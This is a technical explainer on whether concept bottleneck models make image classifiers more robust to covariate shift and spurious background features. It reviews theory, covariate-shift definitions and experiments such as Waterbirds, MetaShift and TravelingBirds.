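# Concept supervision and robustness to covariate shift

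## Covariate shift, spurious features and concept bottleneck models

Concept supervision trains a machine-learning model on labels for human-named properties of its inputs, called concepts, as well as labels for the final answer. The labels for a bird classifier might include each bird's species and concepts such as "black wing", while those for a model that grades knee X-rays might include the severity of the arthritis and the presence or absence of bone spurs. In the best-known design, the concept bottleneck model, one part of the model predicts the concepts from the image and another predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Its main attraction is that a person can read and correct the intermediate predictions. Some researchers also expect it to hold up better than an ordinary model when the inputs in use differ from the training inputs, but that claim needs separate evidence.

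### Covariate shift

Let x stand for an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and y for its label. Covariate shift is the situation in which

P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), while P_train(y|x) = P_test(y|x).

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs (which statisticians call covariates) changes between training and test, but the relation of label to input, P(y|x), stays the same. The term comes from Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, who was considering cases such as sample surveys, where the people observed are distributed differently from the whole population. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected the definitions then in circulation. They found one under which P(y|x) changes, the opposite of the usual meaning, and settled on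 the definition given here.

When only P(x) changes, a model that has learned P(y|x) exactly remains the best possible predictor. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives two conditions for ordinary training to produce such a model: the model family must contain the true rule, and training data must be plentiful. A model too simple to represent the true rule may fit it well only where training examples are dense, as a straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve. The classical remedy is to weight each training example by p_test(x)/p_train(x), so that examples typical of the test data count for more. These weights can be unstable in finite samples, as *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes, and they are undefined for inputs that training never covered, where the denominator is zero.

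Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that this last case has no general solution. Zhao considers a region A of inputs that never occur in training but do occur at test time, and two labelling rules that agree everywhere outside A and disagree everywhere inside it. Both rules produce the same training data, so a learner working from those data alone returns the same model under either rule, and that model must make errors on A under at least one of them. The *Environment and Distribution Shift* chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a real instance. A startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men took its healthy samples from university students, so its training data included few, if any, of the healthy older men whom the test would need to identify as healthy.

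Good performance on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on some assumption that links them to familiar ones. Concept labels are one way to build such an assumption into a model.

### A bird on an unfamiliar background

Suppose a training set contains cuckoos and gulls, with 95% of the cuckoos photographed in forests and 95% of the gulls on beaches. The background is then a spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the training data but not in the test data. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on new photographs with the same proportions, but 5% on a test set with the proportions reversed. The reversal would not affect the accuracy of a classifier that used beak and plumage instead.

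It may seem odd to file this under covariate shift, since the relation between background and species has plainly changed. But x is the whole photograph, and a cuckoo on a beach is still a cuckoo, so P(y|x) stays put and only the frequency of cuckoo-on-beach pictures moves. The argument requires the bird to be visible enough to settle the species. In a picture of a distant silhouette the background would be real evidence, and the same reversal would alter P(y|x) as well. Experiments with swapped backgrounds are thus close to covariate shift without always meeting the definition to the letter. (Moreno-Torres and colleagues would also restrict the term to problems where the input causes the label, which is doubtful for birds. Dive into Deep Learning observes that when the input fully determines the label, the condition holds whichever way the causation runs.)

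*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why a trained model would use the background when the plumage is enough to determine the label. It studies linear classifiers on tasks designed to be easy, in which the reliable feature determines the label perfectly. Correlation alone does not explain the failure. On a toy dataset with one reliable and one spurious feature, each taking two values, the classifier with the widest margin between the classes ignores the spurious feature, however strongly it correlates with the label.

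Real images differ because separating more of them takes larger weights, probably since bigger samples include harder cases. Let ‖w_all‖ be the size of the smallest weights that separate every training example by the reliable features alone, and ‖w_min‖ the same for just the minority whose background is atypical. The minority is small, so ‖w_min‖ is much the smaller number. It is then cheaper to let the background handle the majority and to use the reliable features only for the exceptions, and maximum-margin training picks the cheapest solution. With the spurious feature coded as ±1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that its weight is at least

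1 − 2√(‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖).

If the ratio is 1/100, the weight is at least 0.8. Flipping the background then lowers an example's score by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify any example that had the minimum margin of 1.

They also found a cause in the training process. The first steps of gradient descent increase the weight on the spurious feature in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of training examples whose background agrees with the label. Later steps remove the excess only at a rate of about 1/ln t, where t is training time. To isolate this effect, they took a balanced image set and duplicated the typical examples until they outnumbered the atypical ones ten to one. Neural networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the spurious feature, even though the copies added no new information.

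In another of their experiments, the tint of the pictures changed instead of the background. Most training pictures of cats and dogs had a bluish tint, and all test pictures had a greenish one. The tint was not correlated with the label, but accuracy still fell by 20% or more.

Covariate shift is easy to confuse with label shift and concept shift. Under label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not, as when the test set has a higher proportion of gulls than the training set but they are photographed in the same sorts of places. Swapping backgrounds can leave the proportion of gulls unchanged, but it changes what a typical gull picture looks like. Under concept shift, P(y|x) changes, as when doctors revise the diagnostic criteria for a mental illness and the same patient receives a different diagnosis. "Concept" here means the definition of the class, not a human-named concept such as wing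 colour.

### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its current form. The model computes f(g(x)), where the concept detector g maps the input x to k predicted concepts and the label predictor f maps those k values to the label. Training data consist of triples (x, c, y), where c lists the true concepts and y is the label, but at test time the model needs only x. L_C is the loss that penalises wrong concepts and L_Y is the loss that penalises wrong labels, each summed over the training set. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training a bottleneck with two alternatives. Each model classified photographs of birds into 200 species, and the right-hand column gives its error rate on unshifted test photographs.

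| Model | What training minimises | Error on birds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | L_C(g(x), c) for g and, separately, L_Y(f(c), y) for f | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | L_C(g(x), c) for g; then, with g fixed, L_Y(f(g(x)), y) for f | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c) for both at once | 19.9% |
| End-to-end | L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with no concept labels | 17.5% |
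| Multitask | L_Y for the label plus a weighted L_C for the concepts, both predicted from shared features | 16.2% |

An independent bottleneck trains the label predictor f on true concepts but gives it predicted concepts at test time, so f cannot adjust to the concept detector's mistakes. Sequential training uses predicted concepts to train f, so f can adjust to those mistakes. Joint training also lets the label loss change the concept values. This recovers most of the lost accuracy on birds but risks leakage, in which the values carry information beyond the concepts they name. The weight λ on the concept loss sets the balance. As λ approaches zero, the joint model becomes an end-to-end model, and as λ grows without limit, it approaches the sequential model.

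The bottleneck's effect on accuracy varies with the task. On knee X-rays, with ten clinical concepts and a severity scale from 0 to 3, the joint and sequential bottleneck models had a root mean square error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for the end-to-end model. Radiologists use these clinical features to assign the grade, so predicting it from them alone loses little accuracy.

The multitask model is useful for studying robustness because it receives the same concept labels as a bottleneck model but does not use its predicted concepts to predict the species. Changing a predicted concept by hand therefore leaves the predicted species unchanged, so the model does not allow intervention, the replacement of a predicted concept with its true value at test time. Comparing multitask with end-to-end models shows the effect of the concept labels, and comparing bottleneck with multitask models shows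 the effect of making the prediction pass through the concepts. Many studies compare only a bottleneck with an end-to-end model, which mixes the two effects. Neither the concept labels nor the bottleneck guarantees that g will still detect a black wing correctly once the photographs change.

### Where the concepts come from

Building a bottleneck involves deciding which concepts to use and getting a model to detect them. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann et al., 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers, treats these as separate choices, and people can make either, both or neither.

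The original concept bottleneck models relied on people to label the concepts. The bird dataset pairs 11,788 photographs with 112 yes-or-no attributes, which makes about 1.3 million labels. Koh and colleagues found these labels so noisy that they gave every bird the majority labels of its species. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) names the cost of human annotation as the reason such models scale badly.

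A cheaper source of concept labels is a vision-language model, a network pre-trained on images paired with text. CLIP, the usual choice, turns an image and a phrase into two vectors whose similarity measures how well the phrase fits the image. Matching each image against the phrase "black wing" gives a concept score without an annotator. A language model can also write the phrases. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used GPT-3.5 to list concepts for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. GPT-3.5 produced an average of 26 distinct concepts per class, of which about 17 remained after filtering out long phrases, near-duplicates and restatements of the class name. A bottleneck built this way is called label-free because it needs no human concept labels, though it still uses class labels. A post-hoc bottleneck starts from an already trained network, finds directions in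 its features that correspond to concepts, and fits a new label predictor on those directions. The directions can come from a modest set of labelled examples or from text. CLIP can also skip the concepts and match an image directly against the class names. This is a form of zero-shot classification, which assigns inputs to classes for which the classifier has had no labelled training examples.

Other methods start with unnamed directions and name them later, if at all. For instance, a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a network's features from a few active units in a large pool, and each unit is a candidate concept. *AnyBottle* (2026) starts from such a pool and adds one unit at a time, choosing whichever best explains the remaining errors. The distinction between these methods and those that start with named concepts can be unclear. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic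 Explanations* (2026) names its concepts, has a model mark each as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, and trains the concept detector on those marks.

In the strict sense, concept supervision requires human annotation of the training images. The 2025 survey also counts concepts labelled by language models as supervised. The strict definition is safer for studying robustness, because when a bottleneck built on CLIP withstands a change of background, its robustness may come from CLIP's enormous pre-training set rather than from the concepts. This can be checked with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict the label directly from the same frozen network's features, without concepts. If the probe does as well under the shift, the concepts have not improved robustness. If the bottleneck does clearly better, that is evidence about the effect of routing predictions through text-derived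 scores, but only indirect evidence about the effect of training on human labels.

Koh and colleagues used the same phrase differently, for a linear classifier that extracts concepts from a trained end-to-end network. That classifier got about 9% of bird concepts wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models, which suggests that networks trained only on species labels do not learn all of these concepts.

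### From attribute classifiers to the robustness claim

Researchers were predicting through attributes before such models were called "bottleneck" models. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (2009), Kumar, Berg and colleagues trained classifiers for describable aspects of a face, such as gender and age, and used them to judge whether two photographs show the same person. In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (2009), Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling recognised animals for which they had no training images, using a table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with each animal. End-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate than these systems, and attributes remained in use mainly where training examples were scarce. Interest revived in 2020, when Koh and colleagues showed that almost any network could be turned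 into a bottleneck model by resizing one layer to one unit per concept and adding a concept loss. Knab and colleagues' survey includes two papers from that year and 50 from 2025, and the recent ones increasingly rely on CLIP and language models.

Koh and colleagues also wrote in their 2020 paper that bottleneck models "guided to learn the right concepts" can be more robust to covariate shift. They based this claim on what they called a toy experiment, in which such models made fewer errors than an end-to-end model on images of birds with swapped backgrounds. They cautioned that whether a bottleneck helps depends on the concepts and the shift, and they did not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

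## Why predicting through concepts might help, and what the argument assumes

Koh and colleagues gave a brief reason for expecting a concept bottleneck model to withstand a change of background. Many species share each concept, so a concept appears against many backgrounds in training, and no single background predicts "black wing" as well as it predicts one species. A detector trained on those pictures should rely less on the background, and a label predictor that receives only the detector's output has no other access to it. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

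- Stability: the relation of concepts to label, P(y|c), is the same at test time as in training.
- Completeness: the concepts carry all the information about the label that the input carries.
- Looser ties: each concept is less closely tied to the spurious feature than the label is.
- Accurate detection: as a result, the concept detector g stays accurate on the shifted inputs.
- Isolation: nothing but the concepts reaches the label predictor f.

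If all five assumptions hold, f receives correct concepts and applies a rule that is still correct. The looser ties come from the concept labels, so a multitask model trained on the same labels should benefit from them too, while the isolation comes from the bottleneck. Whether detection stays accurate depends on the detector and the shift, and most of the doubt about the argument concerns this step.

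### Completeness makes the label rule stable

Let c stand for the true concepts, and suppose that the image determines them, so that someone who has the image learns nothing more about the label from the concepts. The rules of probability then give

P(y|c) = ∫ P(y|x) P(x|c) dx.

P(y|c) is the average of P(y|x) over all inputs with concepts c, weighted by how common each input is among them. Covariate shift leaves P(y|x) unchanged but changes P(x), which can change the weights, P(x|c). If the concept set is complete, P(y|x) is the same for every input with concepts c, so the average does not depend on the weights, and P(y|c) is guaranteed to stay the same under covariate shift. This guarantee helps only with combinations of concepts that occurred in training, because f has no training data for any others.

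If the concept set is incomplete, the probability of a label given the concepts can change under covariate shift. Suppose a concept list describes two species of black bird identically, and the first species makes up 80% of the training photographs that fit the description. The best label predictor will always predict the first species for these photographs and be right 80% of the time. If the first species makes up only 20% of such photographs at test time, the same prediction will be right 20% of the time, even though the correct label for each photograph is unchanged. An end-to-end model could have learned to tell the two species apart by a detail missing from the list, such as tail shape, so in this case the bottleneck makes the model less robust.

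Real concept lists have gaps of this kind. In the knee X-ray data, radiologists had recorded most clinical concepts only for patients who at some point met the standard X-ray threshold for arthritis in at least one knee. Koh and colleagues entered zeros for everyone else. The concepts then could not separate most knees of the lowest grade from those of the next, so the researchers merged the two grades. They also dropped eight of the 18 available concepts, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training images and the models could not learn to detect it. Dropping cysts has little effect while they are rare, but at a hospital where they were common, the list could lack a concept needed to predict the grade. A concept set that is nearly complete for the training inputs can therefore be far from complete for the test inputs.

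### Counting the ties between concepts and backgrounds

The claim that concepts have looser ties to the background can be checked by counting. Suppose there are 200 equally common species, and in training each one always appears against its own kind of background. Pick one species and its background, and treat "this background", "this species" and "black wing" as yes-or-no variables. The correlation between the background and the species is 1. If the species is one of m species with black wings, the correlation between the background and the concept is

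√((200 − m) / (199m)).

The correlation is about 0.11 for a concept true of 60 species. Koh and colleagues kept only concepts true of at least ten species, so the correlation is at most 0.31. On average, about one in ten of their concept labels was positive, which corresponds to a concept true of 20 species and a correlation of 0.21.

The formula also implies a tension between making the concepts complete and keeping them weakly correlated with the background. A concept true of a single species (m = 1) identifies that species perfectly, but its correlation with the background is 1, because it is just another name for the species. Rare attributes are the most useful for telling species apart and the most closely tied to particular places. In principle, eight yes-or-no concepts, each true of about half the species, could meet both aims, since they allow 256 combinations, but birds may not have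 eight such visible attributes.

Correlations between a concept and one background at a time also understate the problem. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels, so the species determines the concepts. In the example, the background determines the species and therefore every concept. A detector could score perfectly in training by learning which 60 backgrounds go with "black wing", without using any information from the wing itself.

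That shortcut is harder to learn than the corresponding one for species. An end-to-end model has to associate only one background with each species, whereas the detector has to associate 60 unrelated backgrounds with a single concept, and a black wing looks much the same across all 60. But a network that already recognises kinds of places could still learn the shortcut just by adding up 60 of its existing features. If the backgrounds were reassigned at random, a detector that relied entirely on them would be wrong about 42% of the time, compared with 30% for one that always answered "no".

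Labeling concepts image by image, as in the knee data, can weaken the shortcut. If only 80% of the photographs of a species show a black wing, a detector that uses only the background can predict that concept correctly for at most 80% of them. To do better, it has to use features of the bird.

### Concept lists that contain the spurious feature

In *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024) argue more generally that human concepts are unlikely to be entangled with the spurious features of one dataset, because people have met a very wide range of situations. This may be true of "beak", but people also have concepts for backgrounds. When Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar asked GPT-4 for concepts that would help to recognise a frog, its suggestions included "water habitat".

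In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land or water scenes. The training images showed land birds only on land and water birds only on water. The model used CLIP to detect concepts and selected a small number from a list of 533, including "hooked seabird beak" and "gull-like body", but also "harbor", "lake" and "sea". The assumption that concepts have looser ties to the spurious feature fails completely for these last three, because they describe the background, which is the spurious feature.

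The next table gives the model's accuracy with the concepts it chose, and after retraining on only its bird concepts or only its background concepts.

| Test images | All chosen concepts | Bird concepts only | Background concepts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 99.6% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Water birds on water | 89.3% | 82.7% | 90.0% |
| Land birds on water | 58.0% | 68.1% | 47.6% |
| Water birds on land | 34.9% | 41.3% | 23.2% |

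Removing the background concepts helped on the mismatched images, but accuracy on water birds over land was still below the 50% expected from random guessing. The CLIP score for a phrase such as "gull-like body" probably rises when there is water in the picture. Removing background concepts from the list does not ensure that the scores for the remaining concepts are unaffected by the background. Retraining can also reverse the benefit if it allows new concepts to be selected. On Waterbirds, *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) reports that ordinary retraining replaced the spurious concepts people had removed with new spurious ones.

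A second experiment by Bénard and colleagues shows how completely a label predictor can depend on such a concept. Most of the beds in the training images had cats on or near them, while those in the test images had dogs. An ordinary linear bottleneck recognised 78% of the test beds. When the researchers set the contribution of "cat" to zero, it recognised none. The 78% is odd because the test images were supposed to contain dogs. Perhaps the CLIP score for "cat" was fairly high for dogs too, which would have hidden the predictor's dependence on "cat".

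### How concept errors become label errors

The detector g is itself an end-to-end model that predicts concepts instead of the final label, so it can learn to use a spurious feature for any of the reasons an ordinary classifier can. Predicting through concepts moves the problem of covariate shift from predicting the label to predicting the concepts, and the argument holds only if the problem is easier to solve for concepts.

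How much the detector's mistakes matter depends on the label predictor. A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if moving its input by some distance never changes its output by more than L times that distance. For a numerical label y, such as the severity of arthritis, the error of the whole model then satisfies

|f(g(x)) − y| ≤ |f(g(x)) − f(c)| + |f(c) − y| ≤ L·‖g(x) − c‖ + |f(c) − y|.

The first step adds and subtracts f(c), the prediction from the true concepts, and the second uses the Lipschitz property. Averaging over test inputs gives

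E_test|f(g(x)) − y| ≤ L·E_test‖g(x) − c‖ + E_test|f(c) − y|.

So the test error is at most L times the concept error under shift, plus the error f would make if given the true concepts. Suppose L is 0.5, the detector's errors across the concepts add up to 0.6 on average under shift, and f is wrong by 0.2 on average when given the true concepts. The average error in the predicted grade is then at most 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.5.

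The two terms correspond to two ways a bottleneck can fail. A change in low-level appearance, such as blur, can mainly increase the first term, while a change in which concepts occur together can mainly increase the second. Both terms are defined on test inputs, so high concept accuracy on ordinary validation images does not guarantee that either is small. For classification, the bound applies to the class scores. If f, given the true concepts, scores the correct class at least M above every other class, the prediction stays correct as long as concept errors change each score by less than M/2.

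This is only an upper bound, and it involves no comparison with an end-to-end model. Large weights in f make L large, so a small concept error can cause a large prediction error.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how much classification suffers when concept detectors are trained on different kinds of images from those being classified. The task was to sort artificial images of single objects, which differed in shape, colour and texture, into 36 classes. In the training images, "striped", for instance, had the same meaning but looked different. One set of detectors, trained on abstract patterns, was 98% accurate on such patterns and 77% accurate on the objects. When the researchers applied the correct rule for turning concepts into classes, only 21% of the predicted classes were right, and the mistakes had to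 come from the detectors.

Another set of detectors, trained on images with several objects in each, was even less accurate on single objects, at 70%. Yet applying the correct rule to their outputs gave the right class 99% of the time. These detectors probably ranked the objects correctly but had their yes-or-no thresholds in the wrong place. The directions they learned in the network's feature space had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.47 for the detectors trained on patterns. Yes-or-no accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for the distance ‖g(x) − c‖ in the bound.

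It would be useful to know in advance whether a detector will survive a shift. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a bound from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how models carry over from one kind of data to another:

concept error on the new data ≤ concept error on the old data + d/2 + Ω + λ.

Here d measures how different the two sets of inputs are, Ω accounts for the limited sample size, and λ is the combined error of the best single detector on both sets. To estimate d, they train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and compute 2(1 − 2e), where e is its error rate. If the classifier can only guess, e is 0.5 and d is zero. The estimate requires no concept labels for the new data, and in their experiments its correlation with the detectors' actual errors was above 0.9.

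However, the bound is of little use when the background changes drastically. If the classifier can always distinguish old images from new ones, d/2 equals 1, the largest possible average error for a concept scored between 0 and 1. A detector that used only the wings might still be unaffected. Schmalwasser and colleagues also treat λ as negligible because the concept keeps its meaning under covariate shift, but λ is small only if the family of detectors contains one that works on both sets of images.

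### What else can pass through the bottleneck

Isolation can fail even when the architecture has no side channel, because a numerical concept score can carry information about more than the concept it is named for. Schmalwasser and colleagues give an extreme case, in which the "concepts" are meaningless random combinations of a network's features. If the features vary in only m independent directions, m random combinations are almost certainly enough to reconstruct them exactly, and a suitable label predictor can then reproduce the original network's outputs. A bottleneck model that does this will rely on backgrounds if the original network did.

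On CIFAR-100, adding random concepts to a bottleneck raised accuracy towards that of a model without one. Bottlenecks with the same number of meaningful concepts did only marginally better. A long list of concepts can therefore leave a bottleneck with almost no restriction on the information passing through it.

Leakage does not necessarily reduce robustness. If the concept list omits tail shape but the concept scores happen to convey it, leakage makes up for the missing concept. If the scores convey the background, leakage brings back the spurious feature that the bottleneck was supposed to exclude. Evidence about which of these happens comes mainly from experiments with side channels and human correction.

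### A gain in data efficiency without any shift

Koh and colleagues also proved a result in favour of bottlenecks, and it is easy to mistake it for a result about robustness. It concerns linear regression. The input has d independent, normally distributed components. The k concepts are linear functions of the input plus noise of variance σ_C², and the label is a linear function of the concepts plus noise of variance σ_Y². (The proof also requires the two linear maps to have a standard scale, and the concepts to depend on perpendicular directions of the input.)

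An independent bottleneck estimates the two maps separately, each from n examples, while an end-to-end model estimates a single map from input to label, also from n examples. The excess error of a model is its mean squared error minus that of the best possible predictor. As n grows, the ratio of the two excess errors approaches a limit that satisfies

excess error of bottleneck / excess error of end-to-end ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

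With 10 concepts, 1,000 input components, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.10, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error. The right-hand side rises to 0.51 if the concepts are as noisy as the label, with both variances at 1. It reaches 0.91 if the concepts have ten times the label's noise variance, so there is little to gain in that case.

A bottleneck has an advantage because it learns the high-dimensional step from the cleaner concept labels and estimates only 10 weights from the noisy final label. An end-to-end model must estimate 1,000 weights from the final label, which contains both kinds of noise.

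Both excess errors approach zero as the amount of data grows. With the first set of numbers and about 11,000 examples, the end-to-end model's excess error is 0.11 and the bottleneck's is about 0.011, on top of an unavoidable error of 1.1. Here, training and test inputs come from the same distribution, and there is no spurious feature. Even if the test inputs came from a different distribution, both models would approach the same correct rule with enough data. The failure on swapped backgrounds is different, because more photographs with the same pairing of species and background would not fix it.

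The result fits Koh and colleagues' finding that, on the knee X-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data matched an end-to-end model trained on all of it. On birds, the joint bottleneck had only a slight advantage over the end-to-end model, and only with small training sets. However, data efficiency can be mistaken for robustness, because a model that has learned more from a small training set may score higher on shifted images simply by being more accurate on all images.

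### When a bottleneck beats its unconstrained counterpart

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar study when a bottleneck outperforms a model without one. They consider bottlenecks built on CLIP, where each concept is a direction in the space of image embeddings and a linear layer turns concept scores into a label. The natural baseline is a linear probe on the full embedding. The bottleneck is also a linear probe, but its weights must lie in the space spanned by the concept directions. The unconstrained probe can represent any rule that the bottleneck can, so any advantage of the bottleneck must come from this restriction.

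Two quantities decide whether the restriction helps. One is the number of concepts, k. The other is the misspecification, ε, which is the squared length of the part of the true weight vector that lies outside the span of the concepts. When ε is zero, the concept set is complete for this linear problem. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar conclude that a bottleneck wins when ε is close to zero, that fewer concepts are better as long as ε stays small, and that misspecification matters more as training data become plentiful. Their theorem expresses this as

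R_concept = (1 − n(d − k)/((d + 2)(d − 1)))·R_probe + n(1/d + (d − n)/((d + 2)(d − 1)))·ε,

where R is the expected squared error, n is the number of training examples and d is the dimension of the embedding. It assumes noiseless labels and inputs spread equally in all directions.

The formula does not always hold, because its proof inverts a product of two matrices by a rule that is valid only in special cases. Suppose the true rule in a 512-dimensional embedding is an exact linear combination of 20 concepts. With 40 noiseless examples, least squares on the concept scores recovers the rule exactly, so its error is zero, but the formula gives an error only about 7% below the probe's.

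The qualitative conclusions still hold when the errors are calculated directly for normally distributed inputs. The bottleneck's expected error is ε(n − 1)/(n − k − 1) when n is larger than k + 1. The probe's is (1 − n/d) times the squared length of the true weight vector when n is below d. For example, with 20 concepts, 512 dimensions and ε equal to 10% of that squared length, the bottleneck's error after 100 examples is 0.13 and the probe's is 0.80, in units of the squared length. The two are equal at about 460 examples, and beyond that the probe is better. As with the result of Koh and colleagues, the bottleneck's advantage is in learning from limited data, and no shift is involved.

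A second theorem does address spurious features. It treats a confounder, such as an indoor setting, as another direction in the embedding. Confounders bias a concept's estimated weight in proportion to the overlap between their directions and the concept's, so the weight avoids this bias only if the concept's direction is perpendicular to all of theirs. This is a geometric version of the idea that concepts are less closely tied to spurious features. Its practical weakness is that the scores for two perpendicular directions can still be correlated if the embeddings are not spread equally in all directions.

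Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also consider concept scores with random errors. Noise in one score shrinks its estimated weight towards zero, by half if the noise has the same variance as the concept, and distorts the weights on the other concepts. So if "webbed feet" is hard to detect and "lake" is easy, a label predictor may rely on "lake" even though webbed feet are the more reliable sign.

Their experiments all used the same version of CLIP, with concepts from GPT-4. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they varied the training set from 40 to 10,000 images. Short concept lists did better than longer ones with little data, but worse with more. On three other datasets, of birds, food and textures, the bottleneck did better than the linear probe with fewer than ten images per class and worse with larger training sets, but none of the tests on these four datasets involved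 a shift.

To test shifts, they used MetaShift, a collection of everyday photographs grouped by context, such as "cat with sink". In one test, a classifier had to tell cats from dogs after training on 1,700 images in which most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors. Exceptions made up 0% to 13% of the images. The researchers checked that the concept list, with entries such as "floppy ears" and "bushy tail", contained no words for the surroundings. The bottleneck was more accurate than the probe, and the gap widened as exceptions became rarer. The same held when they replaced the linear layer with a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier. Since both models used the same embedding, CLIP's pre-training alone cannot explain the difference. This is the best evidence in the paper that a well-chosen list helps under shift, though it concerns concepts derived from text, not training on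 human labels.

A second MetaShift test gave more striking results, but they are harder to interpret. It used three pairs of classes (cats and dogs, buses and trucks, elephants and horses), with four training sets for each pair. In the first pair, the dogs appeared with bags, benches, boats or cabinets in training and with shelves in the test images. The bottleneck beat the probe in all 12 cases, usually by more than 10 percentage points and in some by more than 50. But every test image in a pair came from the same class, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would have scored 100% on the dogs. Part of the gap could therefore reflect a tendency to favour one answer.

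In a last test, models trained on 750 CIFAR-10 images classified ImageNet photographs of the same ten kinds of object. The bottleneck scored 78.8% and the probe 70.4%. Embeddings from this version of CLIP have 512 dimensions, so 750 images are few for fitting an unrestricted probe, and the probe may have been less accurate on CIFAR-10 images too. Attributing the gap to robustness would require knowing how much each model's accuracy fell from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, or penalizing large weights in the probe to reduce the effect of having so little data.

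## Bird photographs with swapped backgrounds

Koh and colleagues base their claim about covariate shift on one experiment, for which they built a dataset called TravelingBirds. Unlike the MetaShift tests, this experiment uses concepts that people labelled.

### How TravelingBirds works

The original bird dataset includes a segmentation mask that marks the bird's pixels in each photograph. Koh and colleagues used the masks to cut the birds out and paste them onto photographs from Places, a collection of scenes sorted into categories. In the training images, each of the 200 species has its own randomly chosen category of place. For the test images, they shuffled these assignments so that each species appears in a different category. Black-billed cuckoos, for example, are on forest paths in training and in coffee shops at test time.

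The background identifies the species perfectly in training and points to the wrong species at test time. Waterbirds is a milder test, with only two classes and two kinds of scene.

TravelingBirds is also an instance of the problem that Zhao proved to have no general solution. A network could learn to name the bird, or to name the species that goes with the place. The two rules give the same answer on every training image but different answers on every test image. The training images and species labels fit both rules equally well, so the outcome depends on which rule is easier to learn, what the network learned in pre-training, and any extra labels.

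The extra labels here are each species' majority labels for the 112 concepts. The annotators were crowdworkers, not bird experts, and some called a belly red where others called it reddish-brown. The majority vote removed a lot of this noise, but it also gave wrong labels to some birds, such as females and juveniles whose plumage differs from that in most photographs of their species.

The concept detector was Inception-v3, an image network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the birds. The label predictor was a single linear layer. In the joint model, each concept's loss had a weight of 0.01, for a total of 1.12 across the 112 concepts. The end-to-end model had the same layers, including one with 112 units, but no concept loss, so the narrowness of that layer cannot explain any advantage of a bottleneck model.

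### Label errors and concept errors

The table shows the errors on TravelingBirds beside those on the original photographs.

| Model | Label error, original photographs | Label error, swapped backgrounds | Concept error, original photographs | Concept error, swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
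| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Multitask | 16.2% | not tested | – | – |

The end-to-end model was more accurate than all three bottleneck models on the original photographs, but on swapped backgrounds its label error rate was 13 to 15 percentage points higher than theirs. Results varied by less than 2 points between training runs, so chance does not explain that gap, though it could explain the small differences among the bottleneck models.

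The models tested on swapped backgrounds were trained on composites, while those tested on the original photographs were trained on originals, so the difference between the two columns does not measure the effect of swapping the backgrounds. Measuring that effect would require testing the TravelingBirds models on new composites with the training backgrounds, where the end-to-end model might make very few errors. The models tested on swapped backgrounds can still be compared with each other, because they all used the same training and test images.

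Even the end-to-end model correctly identified 37.3% of the test birds, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Since every test background was associated with a wrong species, the model must have learned a good deal about the birds themselves. The shift also substantially affected the bottleneck models, which got nearly half of their predictions wrong.

A concept error of 7% means about eight wrong concepts per image, compared with about four on the original photographs. This is worse than it sounds, because most concepts are absent from most birds and a detector that always output "no" would usually be right. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that, on the original photographs, a bottleneck model got 96.4% of concepts right overall and all 112 right in 36.4% of images. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have got all 112 right in fewer than 2% of images.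 The mistakes are therefore concentrated in some of the images, as they would be if the detector sometimes confused one species with another and got many concepts wrong at once.

### Why the bottleneck models did better

Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to concepts being less correlated with backgrounds than species are, as in the counting example above. They did not measure how much each model relied on the background, but the independent bottleneck somewhat supports their explanation. Its label predictor was trained only on true concept labels, so it could not have learned to use the background.

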